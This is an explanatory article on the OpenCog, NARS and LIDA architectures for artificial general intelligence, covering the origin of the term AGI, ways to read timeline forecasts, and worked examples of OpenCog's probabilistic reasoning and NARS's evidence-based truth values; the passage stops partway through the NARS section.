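# OpenCog, LIDA and NARS: integrative AGI architectures and their timeline forecasts

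## What is an integrative AGI architecture?

OpenCog, NARS and LIDA are three designs for a computer program with general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who has run several AI companies, leads OpenCog. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, builds NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System). Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis designed LIDA (the Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent). All three projects were active in the 2000s and 2010s. They belonged to a small research community whose members thought a machine with broad abilities needs a design for the whole mind, with reasoning, learning, memory, attention and action working together from the start. Some members also published forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive.

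The community used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that can learn and act across the range of tasks people handle. It called all other AI narrow, meaning built for one task or one kind of task. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives IBM's Deep Blue as the classic case of narrow AI. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but applying its skill to another problem would have required substantial reprogramming. Similarly, to use Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, in insurance, people would have had to rewrite much of it and score the relevant data by hand. The distinction therefore depends less on how well a system performs than on whether it can adapt to a new task itself or needs people to adapt it.

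The AGI community never agreed on how general a system has to be. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he last updated in February 2026, describes the definitions in use. Some people mean a system that can solve every problem humans can solve. Others mean one that can solve every computable problem, which is roughly the standard behind AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent (no computer can run it). Wang's own definition, the one behind NARS, is a system that can *try* to solve any problem it can represent. This is a much weaker requirement, because a machine could meet it and still be bad at most jobs until it had the right experience. Two people who both forecast "AGI by 2025" may therefore not be forecasting the same event.

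### The complaint against mainstream AI

AI research began with the aim of building general intelligence. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote it at the start of their survey of experts, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Large attempts followed, including Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver and, later, Japan's Fifth Generation project, but they missed their goals. According to Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a 2012 volume on the theory of AGI, those failures made most AI researchers wary of grand projects, and the field turned to domain-specific problems and single mental functions.

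In the 2006 paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Wang argued that AI was not what it should be and ought to return to general-purpose systems that adapt to their environment.

Wang and Goertzel report a decent case for the change. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the standard AI textbook, credit it with making the field more rigorous, as researchers built on existing theories, backed claims with theorems or experiments, and worked on real applications instead of toy examples. Wang and Goertzel don't deny the practical achievements, but they reply that the field had split into pieces that nobody could easily reassemble into one coherent system. Most AGI researchers, they write, believed that combining special-purpose systems would not produce a general one.

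The argument depends mostly on that last belief, which was still unproven in 2012. The lack of progress toward general systems is some evidence for it, but the projects that had aimed directly at general intelligence had also failed.

"Abandoned" also overstates the mainstream's break with general AI. Goertzel (2007) himself noted that mainstream AI conferences had recently held workshops on human-level intelligence. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, argued in *AI Magazine* in 2005 for machines that could learn any of the jobs people do. Müller and Bostrom describe general AI as having become a long-term guiding idea for most research, which seems about right. But it was no longer a respectable topic for current work. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he learned at a 2006 workshop how many AI researchers kept quiet about their AGI ambitions,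 and even projects, for fear of their reputations.

### Where the name came from

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper in which Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, discussed war and arms races. Gubrud used the term for AI systems that are at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military job. They need not be conscious or resemble a brain. This definition is based on what the machine can replace and does not favour any particular way of building it.

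Gubrud's phrase didn't catch on, and the people who spread the term came up with it independently. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". *Who coined the term “AGI”?* gives Goertzel's account. He knew the title would cause trouble, so he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was less certain in *Ben Goertzel* (2020), an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said the suggestion came from either Legg or Peter Voss, another AI entrepreneur. He also said that Wang had wanted "general artificial intelligence", which is the order the words take in Chinese.

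The editors saw two drawbacks in "strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred. It implied that existing systems were weak, and philosophers already used it, following John Searle, for the view that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General intelligence", by contrast, recalled the *g* factor, the common element psychologists infer from people's scores on different mental tests.

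In *Artificial general intelligence*, published on 30 November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) distinguished AGI research as work "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". The editors' description of the field therefore included an expectation about timing.

The term AGI spread through a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, then annual conferences from 2008 and a journal from 2009. DeepMind and OpenAI later made it much more widely known by adopting AGI as their stated goal. Wang now complains that many people treat AGI and large language models as the same thing, unaware that the term has other meanings or that other approaches exist.

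### Architectures, and three ways to integrate

A cognitive architecture is a design of memories and processes meant to support all of an agent's thinking. This design stays the same as the agent learns and its knowledge changes. Wang and Goertzel describe it as a blueprint for a whole system, which an AGI project often draws up before building any of the parts.

Researchers disagree about how fixed the architecture must be. In 2010, John Laird and Robert Wray included one structure for all tasks in their list of requirements. Adams and colleagues loosened this, allowing the structure to change, even dramatically, provided the agent, not its programmer, makes the changes. Kristinn Thórisson, whose chapter Wang and Goertzel summarize, goes further and wants the system to grow its own architecture from a small "seed" of code.

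An *integrative* architecture makes several mental functions, and often several AI techniques, work together in one system. OpenCog, NARS and LIDA all fit that description, but they differ a good deal in what they integrate. A simplified, hypothetical example is a robot that has to find a mug in a kitchen it has never seen.

OpenCog connects many algorithms to one shared memory. A logic engine might infer that mugs are probably near the kettle. A pattern miner might find a regularity in how people arrange kitchens, while an evolutionary program learner tries variations on a search routine. Each algorithm stores its results in the shared memory, where the others can use them. The hope is that when one process gets stuck, another will supply what it needs to continue, an effect Goertzel calls cognitive synergy.

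NARS integrates its functions through a single logic. The belief that mugs are kept in cupboards, the goal of holding the mug and the action of opening a door are all sentences in the same formal language, and one set of inference rules works on all of them. If the cupboard turns out to be empty, the system uses inference both to revise its belief and to plan its next move. It has no separate planner or learning module to connect, so it integrates functions while using hardly any variety of algorithms.

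LIDA's designers turned theories of human cognition into modules for perception, several kinds of memory, attention and the choice of actions. The modules run in a repeating cycle. The robot perceives the worktop, its memories supply associations, the attention module selects the most important material and sends it to the other modules, and the robot chooses an action. Finding the mug takes many cycles. Franklin's chapter in Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the volume from the Bethesda workshop, compares the cycle to an atom from which longer thinking is built.

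Wang uses different categories. He calls a project "hybrid" if it develops separate functions first and connects them afterwards, "integrated" if it designs the architecture first and then the modules to fit, and "unified" if it extends a single core technique step by step. By these definitions NARS is unified, and it is integrative only in the broad sense that one system is supposed to cover many functions. LIDA is clearly integrated. OpenCog also began with a plan of the whole system, but its algorithms come from different theories, so it faces the difficulty Wang associates with hybrids, that of making such techniques compatible. NARS avoids this problem, but its single logic may not extend to every function, such as vision. LIDA depends a good deal on whether its designers separated the functions in the right places.

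One chapter of *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* bases the case for combining algorithms on two hypotheses. The first is that, for most characteristics of human-level intelligence, at least one existing algorithm already shows that characteristic. The second is that no single algorithm shows all of them. If both are true, it makes sense to build hybrids in which one algorithm's strength covers another's weakness.

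Another chapter in the same volume argues that the behaviour of a complex system can be virtually impossible to derive from the rules that govern its parts. If minds are like that, a designer can't tell from a blueprint whether the assembled system will think, and has to find out by systematic experiment. Laird and Wray, quoted by Adams and colleagues, also warn that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may not be extendable to the rest without losing what it already had. So a working half of an architecture may be weak evidence of how long the other half will take, or whether it will work.

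### Deep learning

Deep learning, by contrast, trains many-layered neural networks on data. Large language models are its best-known product. A neural network is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers little by little, over a huge number of examples, to reduce the network's errors. People choose the network's layout, the data and the measure of error, but they don't write a reasoning module or a separate memory for facts. Instead, a single network learns its behaviour from the data, and such networks have tended to become more capable as developers supply more data and computing power. Wang dates the approach's impressive progress from 2012, when OpenCog, NARS and LIDA already existed.

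### What kind of forecast is it?

The builders make several kinds of forecasts, and it is easy to score one kind as if it were another. Suppose a researcher named Ada is building a system called Loom, and the milestone is passing a university entrance exam.

A project forecast gives a date for what the forecaster's own system will do, such as "Loom will pass the exam by 2030". A field forecast, such as "Some machine will pass the exam by 2030", comes true if anyone's machine passes by then, using any method. If a rival's program passes in 2029 while Loom is still failing, Ada's field forecast has come true, but her project forecast is on course to fail. Builders often say "we", and it takes some care to tell whether they mean their team or everyone.

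Conditions complicate things further. "If Loom gets ten million dollars a year, it will pass within eight years" is a conditional forecast. "Loom will pass by 2030, funded or not" is unconditional. Müller and Bostrom's survey has a real example of a condition, a mild one: they asked respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption before naming a year. A funding condition is far more likely to fail, and then the two kinds of forecast come apart. Write $M$ for the milestone by a given date and $F$ for the funding. Then

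$$P(M) = P(M \mid F)\,P(F) + P(M \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F).$$

Suppose Ada gives Loom an 80% chance with the money and 5% without it, and thinks the money has a 10% chance of arriving. Her unconditional forecast is then (0.80 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.90), or 12.5%. Someone who remembers only the 80% will think she was wildly optimistic. But if the money never comes, the 80% is untested, so she deserves neither blame nor credit for it. This assumes she stated the condition in advance, rather than adding it after the deadline as an excuse.

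A forecast of when a machine will pass the exam is separate from a forecast of which method it will use. Müller and Bostrom asked one question about timing and another about which research approaches would contribute most, with options that included both integrated cognitive architectures and artificial neural networks. Predicting both the date and the method is riskier than predicting either alone. Ada might predict that a machine will pass by 2030 and that the first to pass will use her method, a cognitive architecture. If she gives the date a 50% chance, and the method a 60% chance if the date holds, she gives the two together only a 30% chance. If a neural network is the first to pass, in 2029, she will have been right about the date but wrong about the method, and the correct date is no evidence for her design.

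## How was OpenCog supposed to produce general intelligence?

OpenCog is open-source software, and CogPrime is the design for a mind that Goertzel's team tried to build with it. Much of OpenCog's code came from Novamente, a proprietary system that Goertzel started in 2001 and that Wang also worked on. The team released large parts of Novamente as OpenCog in 2008 (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, *OpenCog Hyperon*, 2023). *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012) gives an overview of the design, and Goertzel's book *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* explains how to combine subsystems that come from different theories. Only part of CogPrime existed as code in 2012, so much of the design describes what Goertzel expected a finished system to do.

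Goertzel defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited resources. He notes that Hutter had shown that a trivially simple program could reach any level of intelligence if efficiency didn't matter. Most of CogPrime's machinery therefore exists to save computation.

In 2007 and 2008 the OpenCog team used a variant of the system, called OpenPetBrain, to control dogs in a virtual world. The dogs learned behaviours through imitation and reward, responded to commands and explored on their own, although Goertzel concedes that they weren't close to real dogs in intelligence. As a hypothetical example, suppose one of them has to fetch a ball that its owner, Maya, has hidden. Goertzel's list of tasks for a preschool robot includes a similar one, in which the robot learns by trial and reward which box usually holds a red ball.

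### The Atomspace

The Atomspace, the memory that OpenCog's algorithms share, is a weighted, labelled hypergraph. An ordinary graph consists of nodes (dots) joined in pairs by links (lines), but a link in a hypergraph can join any number of nodes. In OpenCog's version, a link can also point to another link, and a node can contain a whole hypergraph. The developers call both nodes and links Atoms.

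Links to links are useful because a lot of knowledge is about other knowledge. "Maya hid the ball" is a link between Maya, the ball and the relation of hiding. To record that Maya's brother doesn't know she hid it, the system attaches another link to the first. In Goertzel's example, one link marks him as incompetent, and a second link containing the first restricts that judgement to golf.

Each Atom has a type label and two kinds of weights, a truth value and an attention value. The truth value combines a strength, which is roughly a probability, with a measure of how much evidence there is for it. If Maya put 4 of 5 toys in boxes, or 400 of 500, the strength is 0.8 in both cases, but the second has far more evidence. The attention value combines short-term and long-term importance. Having both weights lets logical inference and something loosely like neural activation work on the same network.

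CogPrime keeps some knowledge outside the Atomspace. It stores many procedures as programs in Combo, a small variant of the programming language LISP, and replays remembered or imagined events in a 3D simulation. The 2012 design included deep learning only for raw vision and movement. Goertzel wanted a separate system, such as DeSTIN, to handle these because he doubted that CogPrime's own algorithms could process so much sensor data in real time.

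Goertzel also wanted the network to hold most concepts in two forms at once, which he calls "glocal" memory. The dog's concept of a ball would have a key, consisting of a few explicit facts and strong associations, and a map, consisting of many weak associations with chasing, grass, Maya and so on. Activating the key usually activates the map, and activating enough of the map activates the key. If the system lost the key, it could probably rebuild something close to it from the map. Goertzel conjectures that this would combine the strengths of logic with those of neural networks.

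### Goals and attention

A CogPrime system starts with a few preprogrammed goals, such as pleasing its teacher. When Maya tells the dog to fetch, the system infers that bringing her the ball would please her, so finding the ball becomes a subgoal. It then needs a rule of the form

$$\text{Context} \wedge \text{Procedure} \rightarrow \text{Goal}.$$

Goertzel calls such a rule a cognitive schematic. It means that if the context holds and the system carries out the procedure, the system can expect to achieve the goal, and the rule's truth value gives the degree of certainty. Older architectures such as Soar and ACT-R have similar if-then rules, but CogPrime attaches an uncertain truth value to every rule and allows rules with blanks.

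Most of the system's thinking consists of filling in the blanks in a rule or estimating how reliable a complete rule is. Here the context is that Maya has hidden the ball, the goal is to have it, and the procedure is blank. In one of Goertzel's examples, the context is blank: a dog has got food by begging before, and the system has to work out when begging will succeed again, probably when a friendly person is around.

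The Atomspace may contain far more Atoms than CogPrime can consider while Maya waits, so CogPrime uses an attention system called ECAN. Important Atoms hold an artificial currency and pass some of it on to related Atoms. The subgoal of finding the ball gets currency from the goal of pleasing Maya and passes some to the Atoms for the ball, for boxes and for earlier games of fetch. The Atoms with the highest short-term importance form the attentional focus, where most of the inference happens. Long-term importance determines which Atoms stay in memory. If the dog looks behind the sofa and finds nothing, the Atoms for that attempt lose most of their short-term importance but can keep enough long-term importance for the system to recall them in a later game.

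The currency spreads between associated Atoms, and the system learns these associations from which Atoms tend to matter at the same time. Spreading activation along associations is an old idea in AI, and Goertzel claims only that his use of economics to regulate it is new. He also admits that ECAN is a very simple process without help from the other algorithms. It can bring boxes to the dog's attention because boxes came up in earlier games, but it can't infer that this ball is too big for any of them.

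### Reasoning with probabilities

CogPrime uses Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), its system for reasoning with uncertain statements, to work out where the ball probably is. Suppose the dog remembers 1,000 objects around the house and garden. Of these, 200 are in boxes, and 180 of the boxed objects are in the shed. The shed contains 300 objects in total, so 120 of the 800 unboxed objects are there too. The dog also remembers 20 toys that Maya has hidden, 16 of them in boxes, but not where those boxes were. How likely is a toy that Maya hides to be in the shed?

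Write $A$ for toys that Maya hides, $B$ for objects in boxes and $C$ for objects in the shed. The strength $s_{AB}$ is the share of $A$ that is also in $B$, which is 0.8, and $s_{BC}$ is 0.9. Of all objects, a share $s_B = 0.2$ is in boxes and a share $s_C = 0.3$ is in the shed. The deduction formula is

$$s_{AC} = s_{AB}\,s_{BC} + (1 - s_{AB})\,\frac{s_C - s_B\,s_{BC}}{1 - s_B}.$$

The first term covers toys in boxes and the second covers the rest. The fraction is the share of unboxed objects that are in the shed, here 120 out of 800, or 0.15. So

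$$s_{AC} = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75,$$

and the dog should give the shed a 75% chance.

The formula follows from elementary probability theory under an independence assumption. Once you know whether an object is in a box, learning that Maya hid it must not change the probability that it is in the shed. In symbols, $P(C \mid A, B) = P(C \mid B)$, and the same holds with "not $B$" in place of $B$.

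Maya could easily break this assumption. If she dislikes spiders, she may keep all her toys out of the shed, with the 16 boxed ones among the 20 boxed objects outside it and the other 4 behind the sofa. Every number in the formula would be the same, but the right answer would be zero. The mathematics is sound, but the 75% is only as good as the assumption, and a long chain of deductions is reliable only if the assumption holds at least roughly at every step.

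A single number per statement also does not show how much evidence the number is based on. Goertzel accepted this part of Wang's criticism, though he kept probability theory, which Wang rejects as a basis for AGI. Goertzel's team developed "indefinite probabilities", a variant of methods that replace an exact probability with a less precise one. PLN calculates how uncertainty in the premises carries over to the conclusion.

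PLN can answer a question by working backwards from it. It lists the combinations of rules and stored facts that might give an answer, uses similar past inferences to estimate how promising each one is, and then repeats the procedure for whatever the promising ones still need. Each step can lead to many more, so the number of possible chains grows very quickly. Some chains also reach a point where memory holds little or nothing useful, for example if the dog has never seen Maya hide anything.

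### Evolving programs

When inference stalls, the system can turn to MOSES, its method for learning programs by artificial evolution. MOSES starts with a population of short programs and scores each one on how well it does the task, with a penalty for length. It then looks for features that the better programs share, generates new programs likely to have those features, and repeats the process. It also rewrites programs into a standard form, so that two programs that do the same thing in different ways are easier to compare. Goertzel regards this rewriting as essential because without it, a learning algorithm would find it too hard to generalize from the programs it has tried to the ones it hasn't.

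For the dog, MOSES could evolve a program that distinguishes places where earlier searches succeeded from places where they failed. The result might be a rule such as "if Maya came back with muddy shoes, look outdoors first". PLN can use the rule once the system has translated it into logical links. The system could also try the new search routine in its internal simulation before the dog moves.

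The difficulty is again the number of possibilities. With ten building blocks, there are 100,000 sequences of length five and ten billion of length ten, and most are useless. Goertzel reports significant evidence that MOSES does dramatically better than genetic programming, the standard evolutionary method, on the relevant classes of problems, but says complex procedures still needed more work. The team had also used MOSES commercially, for instance on genetic and financial data. MOSES is therefore one of the better-tested parts of CogPrime, though the tests were of a data-analysis tool and provide little evidence about its role in a mind.

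Suppose the dog can now either search the boxes in the shed, with an estimated 75% chance of success, or follow Maya's brother around, with a 30% chance. If both take similar effort, the system chooses the shed. If the ball turns up there in a box, the system updates its record from 16 of 20 hidden toys being in boxes to 17 of 21, and the Atoms that contributed to the success gain importance. Goertzel writes that his team had tested this way of handling goals, with PLN and ECAN working together, only in fairly simple virtual-world cases.

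### Cognitive synergy

PLN and MOSES both face a combinatorial explosion, in which the possibilities multiply faster than any computer can check them. Goertzel expects the two to escape it together through cognitive synergy. When one process stalls on a problem, the system converts the problem into another kind of knowledge, which a different process can work on. He doesn't claim to have a version of either algorithm that escapes the explosion alone.

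He illustrates this with a robot in a preschool that has to predict whether a new playmate will become a regular visitor. PLN finds no promising chain of inference, so the system gives MOSES lists of people who did and didn't become regulars. MOSES finds that older males wearing ties tend not to. The new playmate is wearing a tuxedo, so the rule doesn't quite apply, but PLN can infer that a tuxedo is similar to a tie because both are fancy dress, and extend the rule to him. The conclusion needs both algorithms, since PLN had no rule to start from and the rule MOSES found was too specific.

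PLN can in turn help MOSES evaluate an untested program by drawing analogies with similar programs that have already succeeded or failed. ECAN can pick out which old problems are relevant, and a pattern miner can search past inferences for lines of reasoning that tended to work.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could shorten the search. If an answer takes six steps of inference and there are ten options at each step, there are a million possible chains. If the other processes can reliably cut the ten options to three, only 729 remain. But their help has to be both accurate and fast. If each cut has a 90% chance of keeping the correct option, the correct chain survives all six cuts only about 53% of the time. The shortened search also needs help at 364 points, so if each request takes as long as checking 3,000 chains, checking all million would be quicker.

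Goertzel recognizes that the processes take time to help each other, and he requires that they do so without unreasonable delays. Only measurements of speed and error rates can show whether real processes meet that requirement. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning*, by Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, presented synergy in 2011 as a hypothesis. A year later Goertzel called the synergies "absolutely critical" to the design, but noted that his team had proved no theorems about them and had seen them in practice only in simple cases.

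### From a finished system to a human-level mind

Goertzel's argument that CogPrime would reach human-level intelligence rests on fourteen claims. The main line of it goes roughly like this:

1. A system is generally intelligent if it can use perception and memory to predict which actions will achieve its goals, across a wide enough range of goals and situations.
2. With affordable computers, it can do this only if it handles different kinds of memory in different ways and the processes help one another past their bottlenecks.
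3. PLN, MOSES, ECAN and the other parts of CogPrime will help one another in this way.
4. Given a suitable body and education, the system's network will develop the large-scale structures that a mind needs, including hierarchies of concepts and a model of itself.
5. A completed and educated CogPrime system will therefore reach human-level general intelligence.

Goertzel doesn't present this argument as a proof. He writes that mathematics can't yet analyse how such complex systems behave in the real world, and that his team hadn't built and taught enough of CogPrime to provide convincing evidence. *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*, by Goertzel, Ke and colleagues, also describes the argument as qualitative.

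Step 1 is mostly a matter of definition. For step 2, Goertzel cites the human brain, which has special structures for skills and for motivation, and decades of experience with narrow AI. He grants that a single method could surely handle every kind of knowledge, but he expects it to be unacceptably inefficient. His argument depends on this inefficiency, so it could fail if computers became much cheaper or a single method worked much better than he expected.

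The argument seems to depend most on step 3, the conjecture about synergy. Many of the fourteen claims are only that some method is *one* good way to do a job, so if it failed, another could replace it, as another logic could replace PLN. Multiplying fourteen separate probabilities together would therefore be unfair to Goertzel, who stresses that not all of his ideas have to be right. But nothing could replace synergy, because he expects the algorithms to fail from combinatorial explosion without it.

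Step 4 is also a conjecture. Goertzel thinks a hierarchy of concepts is very likely to form if the system operates in a world that it has organized hierarchically, but he says that nothing in PLN or the pattern miner guarantees it. He wanted to educate the system in something like a preschool, through play, imitation, reward and instruction. In 2012 he thought neither virtual worlds nor robots were quite good enough for this. In 2009 and 2010 his team had connected OpenCog to the Nao, a small humanoid robot, in what he calls an extremely simplistic way.

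Goertzel's fullest illustration of the whole system at work is a thought experiment. A teacher asks a CogPrime agent to build something out of blocks that the teacher hasn't seen before. After a few false starts, the agent combines its concepts of a car and a man, builds a figure with wheels and arms, and calls it a "car man". Goertzel explains in detail how nearly every process in the design would contribute. This shows that the parts have compatible roles on paper, but it is no evidence that they would succeed in building such a figure, or do so in a reasonable time.

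He then suggests that a system capable of this would be "not that far" from adult-level intelligence, because it would already have all the basic components and interactions. He offers little support for this claim. He acknowledges that CogPrime lacks the mechanisms by which a young human brain develops, so getting from child to adult level would take a lot more work, and he gives no way to estimate how much.

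All the same, he concluded that human-level AGI needed no new scientific breakthrough, "merely" several years of sustained effort by a moderate-sized team. This is hard to square with what he says about synergy. If the central mechanism had worked only in simple cases, then whether it would work in hard ones was still a scientific question, and a team could finish all the engineering and find that the answer was no. (Testing the parts early wouldn't have settled it either, since in his view they reveal little about the design until nearly all of it runs together.)

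### The Hyperon redesign

By about 2020 OpenCog's developers were having trouble with its scale and with how hard it was to use. Two of them, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, had connected it to Torch, a neural network library. The combination worked but was inefficient, because OpenCog was considerably slower than Torch, especially when Torch ran on graphics processors. Goertzel and colleagues say this inefficiency was a meaningful part of why the developers started again almost from scratch. The new system, OpenCog Hyperon, has the same basic theory of mind as the old one, which the developers now call OpenCog Classic.

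Hyperon still has an Atomspace at its centre. The main addition is a programming language, MeTTa (short for Meta Type Talk), whose programs are themselves part of the Atomspace. A MeTTa program searches the network for patterns and rewrites parts of it. In an example from the Hyperon paper, the Atomspace contains the statements that Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot. A program searches for every $x$ that is a robot and returns "I know $x$ the robot" for each match. The only match is Sophia, so the result is "I know Sophia the robot".

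Ordinary database software can do that. MeTTa also matches queries against stored statements that have blanks of their own, such as general rules, if the system can fill the blanks on both sides without contradiction. According to Potapov, no existing graph query engine supported this, which is one reason the team built its own.

Goertzel had long thought that AGI researchers should avoid inventing a language, having seen people spend 30 years on the language instead of the AI. Potapov's case for inventing one anyway is that a reasoning system can't examine rules written in Python the way it examines facts in its own memory. If the rules are in the Atomspace, the system can reason about them and change them. In the dog example, Hyperon could detect that its rule for searching boxes keeps failing and rewrite the rule with the same operations it uses on facts about boxes. This makes self-modification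 possible in principle, but the system would still need a way to tell which rules are better.

Neural networks can connect to Hyperon through "grounded" atoms, which wrap data or executable code from outside MeTTa. One of these could contain a call to a language model. If the dog's owner said "it's where we keep the rakes", the model could turn this into a statement about the shed, which PLN could treat as uncertain evidence. The network would remain a black box, since MeTTa could access its output but not the calculations behind it. Goertzel made a similar point about perception in 2012. He thought that a black-box connection could give a robot reasonable abilities, but that robust intelligence would need links between the inner parts of the two systems. The Hyperon team doesn't expect language models, or any architecture centred on them, to be enough for human-level AGI.

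A more recent white paper by Goertzel describes a closer connection. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries news, the paper combines Hyperon with a cognitive design called PRIMUS and places neural patterns in the Atomspace alongside goals and facts, so that neural and symbolic processes can work on the same memory without external data calls. Sharing memory wouldn't by itself make the symbolic processes faster, though, and the Torch experiment was inefficient because OpenCog itself was slow.

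Hyperon is also meant to run on a distributed Atomspace, which spreads the memory over many machines. This makes room for more Atoms, but an inference that needs Atoms from several machines has to wait for data to cross the network. For both the distributed version and the one that runs in a single computer's working memory, the team chose simpler forms of storage over existing graph databases, partly because those databases handle links between links poorly.

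The 2023 paper's technical results on Hyperon concern its language, MeTTa. The team formally defined what MeTTa programs do, and in 2022 Jonathan Warrell demonstrated a concise MeTTa version of a set theory in which sets can contain themselves. These results show what the language can express, but they don't test whether a Hyperon system can learn or reason well. A later release improved the Atomspace and MeTTa. Goertzel was announcing a research platform rather than a working general intelligence, and SecurityBrief Asia quotes him describing the framework as a place for developers to experiment and build towards AGI.

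The boldest announcement is about speed. *About MORK (MORKL and MM2)*, a post on the project's forum, describes MORK as an engine that keeps the network in a computer's working memory and runs MeTTa's heaviest operations on it. *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, the project's page for the code, says MORK has the "potential" to speed up important uses by thousands to millions of times, and compares the gain to the difference between a crocodile's brain and a human's. This is a projection, not a benchmark result. Even the full speedup wouldn't remove the need for synergy, because the number of possible inference chains grows so quickly with their length. With ten options at each step, a millionfold speedup would take a computer from checking every chain of six inferences to checking every chain of twelve.

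## How does NARS reason when knowledge and time run short?

Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Goertzel's definition also mentions limited resources, but Wang makes the shortage central. In his view, a system with enough knowledge and time for a problem would not need intelligence to solve it. In *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, Wang (2025) concludes that an intelligent system should run on finite processing capacity, work in real time, accept tasks nobody planned for and learn from experience.

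Much ordinary computing fails this test. *NARS an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Project*, a tutorial by Isaev and Hammer from Wang's group, excludes instinct, exhaustive search, repeated routines and fixed algorithms such as sorting. A sorting program fails because it never has anything to adapt to, even though its output is always correct.

Traditional logic also fails when knowledge and time are short. A mathematician's proof starts from axioms, statements whose truth value never changes. Its rules never lead from a truth to a falsehood, and it can take any finite amount of time. NARS has no axioms (hence "non-axiomatic"), no guaranteed answers and no unlimited search. Wang counts a conclusion as rational if it is the best one the system could find with the evidence and time it had, so a rational conclusion can be false. This seems a fair standard for an agent in the real world,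 but it makes NARS hard to fault, because a supporter can blame almost any wrong answer on limited experience. The design therefore needs tests of how often its answers are right.

### Statements and evidence

NARS stores its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, Narsese. The basic sentence is an inheritance statement, $S \rightarrow P$, which means roughly "S is a kind of P". *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification* (Wang, 2010) defines the evidence for such a statement by counting terms. For "penguins are birds", the positive evidence consists of known kinds of penguin that are also birds, and known properties of birds that penguins share. The negative evidence consists of kinds of penguin that aren't birds, and properties of birds that penguins lack. Suppose the system knows only that birds have feathers, lay eggs and fly, and that penguins have feathers and lay eggs but don't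 fly. It has two pieces of positive evidence and one of negative.

Write $w^+$ for the amount of positive evidence and $w$ for the total. Every statement has a truth value made up of a frequency $f$ and a confidence $c$:

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w + k}.$$

The constant $k$ is usually 1. Wang calls it a "personality parameter" because a system with a larger $k$ needs more evidence to reach the same confidence. He doesn't think there is a best value. With $k = 1$, the penguin statement has a frequency of 0.67 and a confidence of 0.75. For the toys in the OpenCog example, 4 out of 5 and 400 out of 500 both give a frequency of 0.8, but the confidence is 0.83 for the smaller sample and 0.998 for the larger.

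Confidence measures how little the frequency can change when the next $k$ pieces of evidence arrive, not the probability that the statement is true. With $k = 1$, nine positive pieces of evidence and no negative ones give $f = 1$ and $c = 0.9$. A positive tenth piece keeps the frequency at 1, and a negative one lowers it to 0.9, so the frequency can change by at most 0.1, which equals $1 - c$. No finite amount of evidence brings the confidence to 1, so no belief becomes an axiom.

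### Deduction, induction, abduction and revision

*A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang's online book, describes four rules as the core of the logic. Deduction, induction and abduction each combine two statements that share a term. Revision combines two truth values for the same statement. Here are the three combining rules for the kitchen robot, if every premise has $f = 1$ and $c = 0.9$ (the examples are hypothetical):

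| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Crockery belongs in cupboards; mugs are crockery | Mugs belong in cupboards | 0.81 |
| Induction | Mugs belong in cupboards; mugs are crockery | Crockery belongs in cupboards | about 0.45 |
| Abduction | Crockery is breakable; vases are breakable | Vases are crockery | about 0.45 |

All three conclusions have a frequency of 1, because none of the premises contains any negative evidence. The difference is in the confidence. For deduction, with the premises numbered in the order of the table, the formulas are

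$$f = f_1 f_2, \qquad c = f_1 c_1 f_2 c_2,$$

so the confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each premise rests on the equivalent of nine pieces of evidence, and the conclusion on the equivalent of about 4.3. The loss grows with every step. A chain of deductions from ten such premises ends with a confidence of only 0.35.

For induction, the formulas are

$$f = f_1, \qquad c = \frac{f_2 c_1 c_2}{f_2 c_1 c_2 + k},$$

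which gives 0.81 / 1.81, or about 0.45. The robot has learned about crockery in general from a single kind of crockery, and the rule treats that as 0.81 of one piece of evidence. Even with premises that were certain, it would be one piece at most, for a confidence of 0.5. Abduction has the same ceiling, and the vase shows why it should. Vases are breakable, but they aren't crockery. NARS draws the conclusion anyway and relies on the low confidence, and on later evidence, to keep it from doing much harm.

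NARS strengthens weak conclusions through revision, which adds up independent evidence. If the robot repeats the induction with plates, it gains another 0.81 of a piece of evidence that crockery belongs in cupboards. The total is then 1.62, and the confidence rises to 1.62 / 2.62, or about 0.62. It would take twelve such inductions to bring the confidence above 0.9. If the third kind of crockery is bowls, and they belong on an open shelf, the frequency drops to 0.67, but the confidence still rises to about 0.71 because conflicting evidence also adds to the total.

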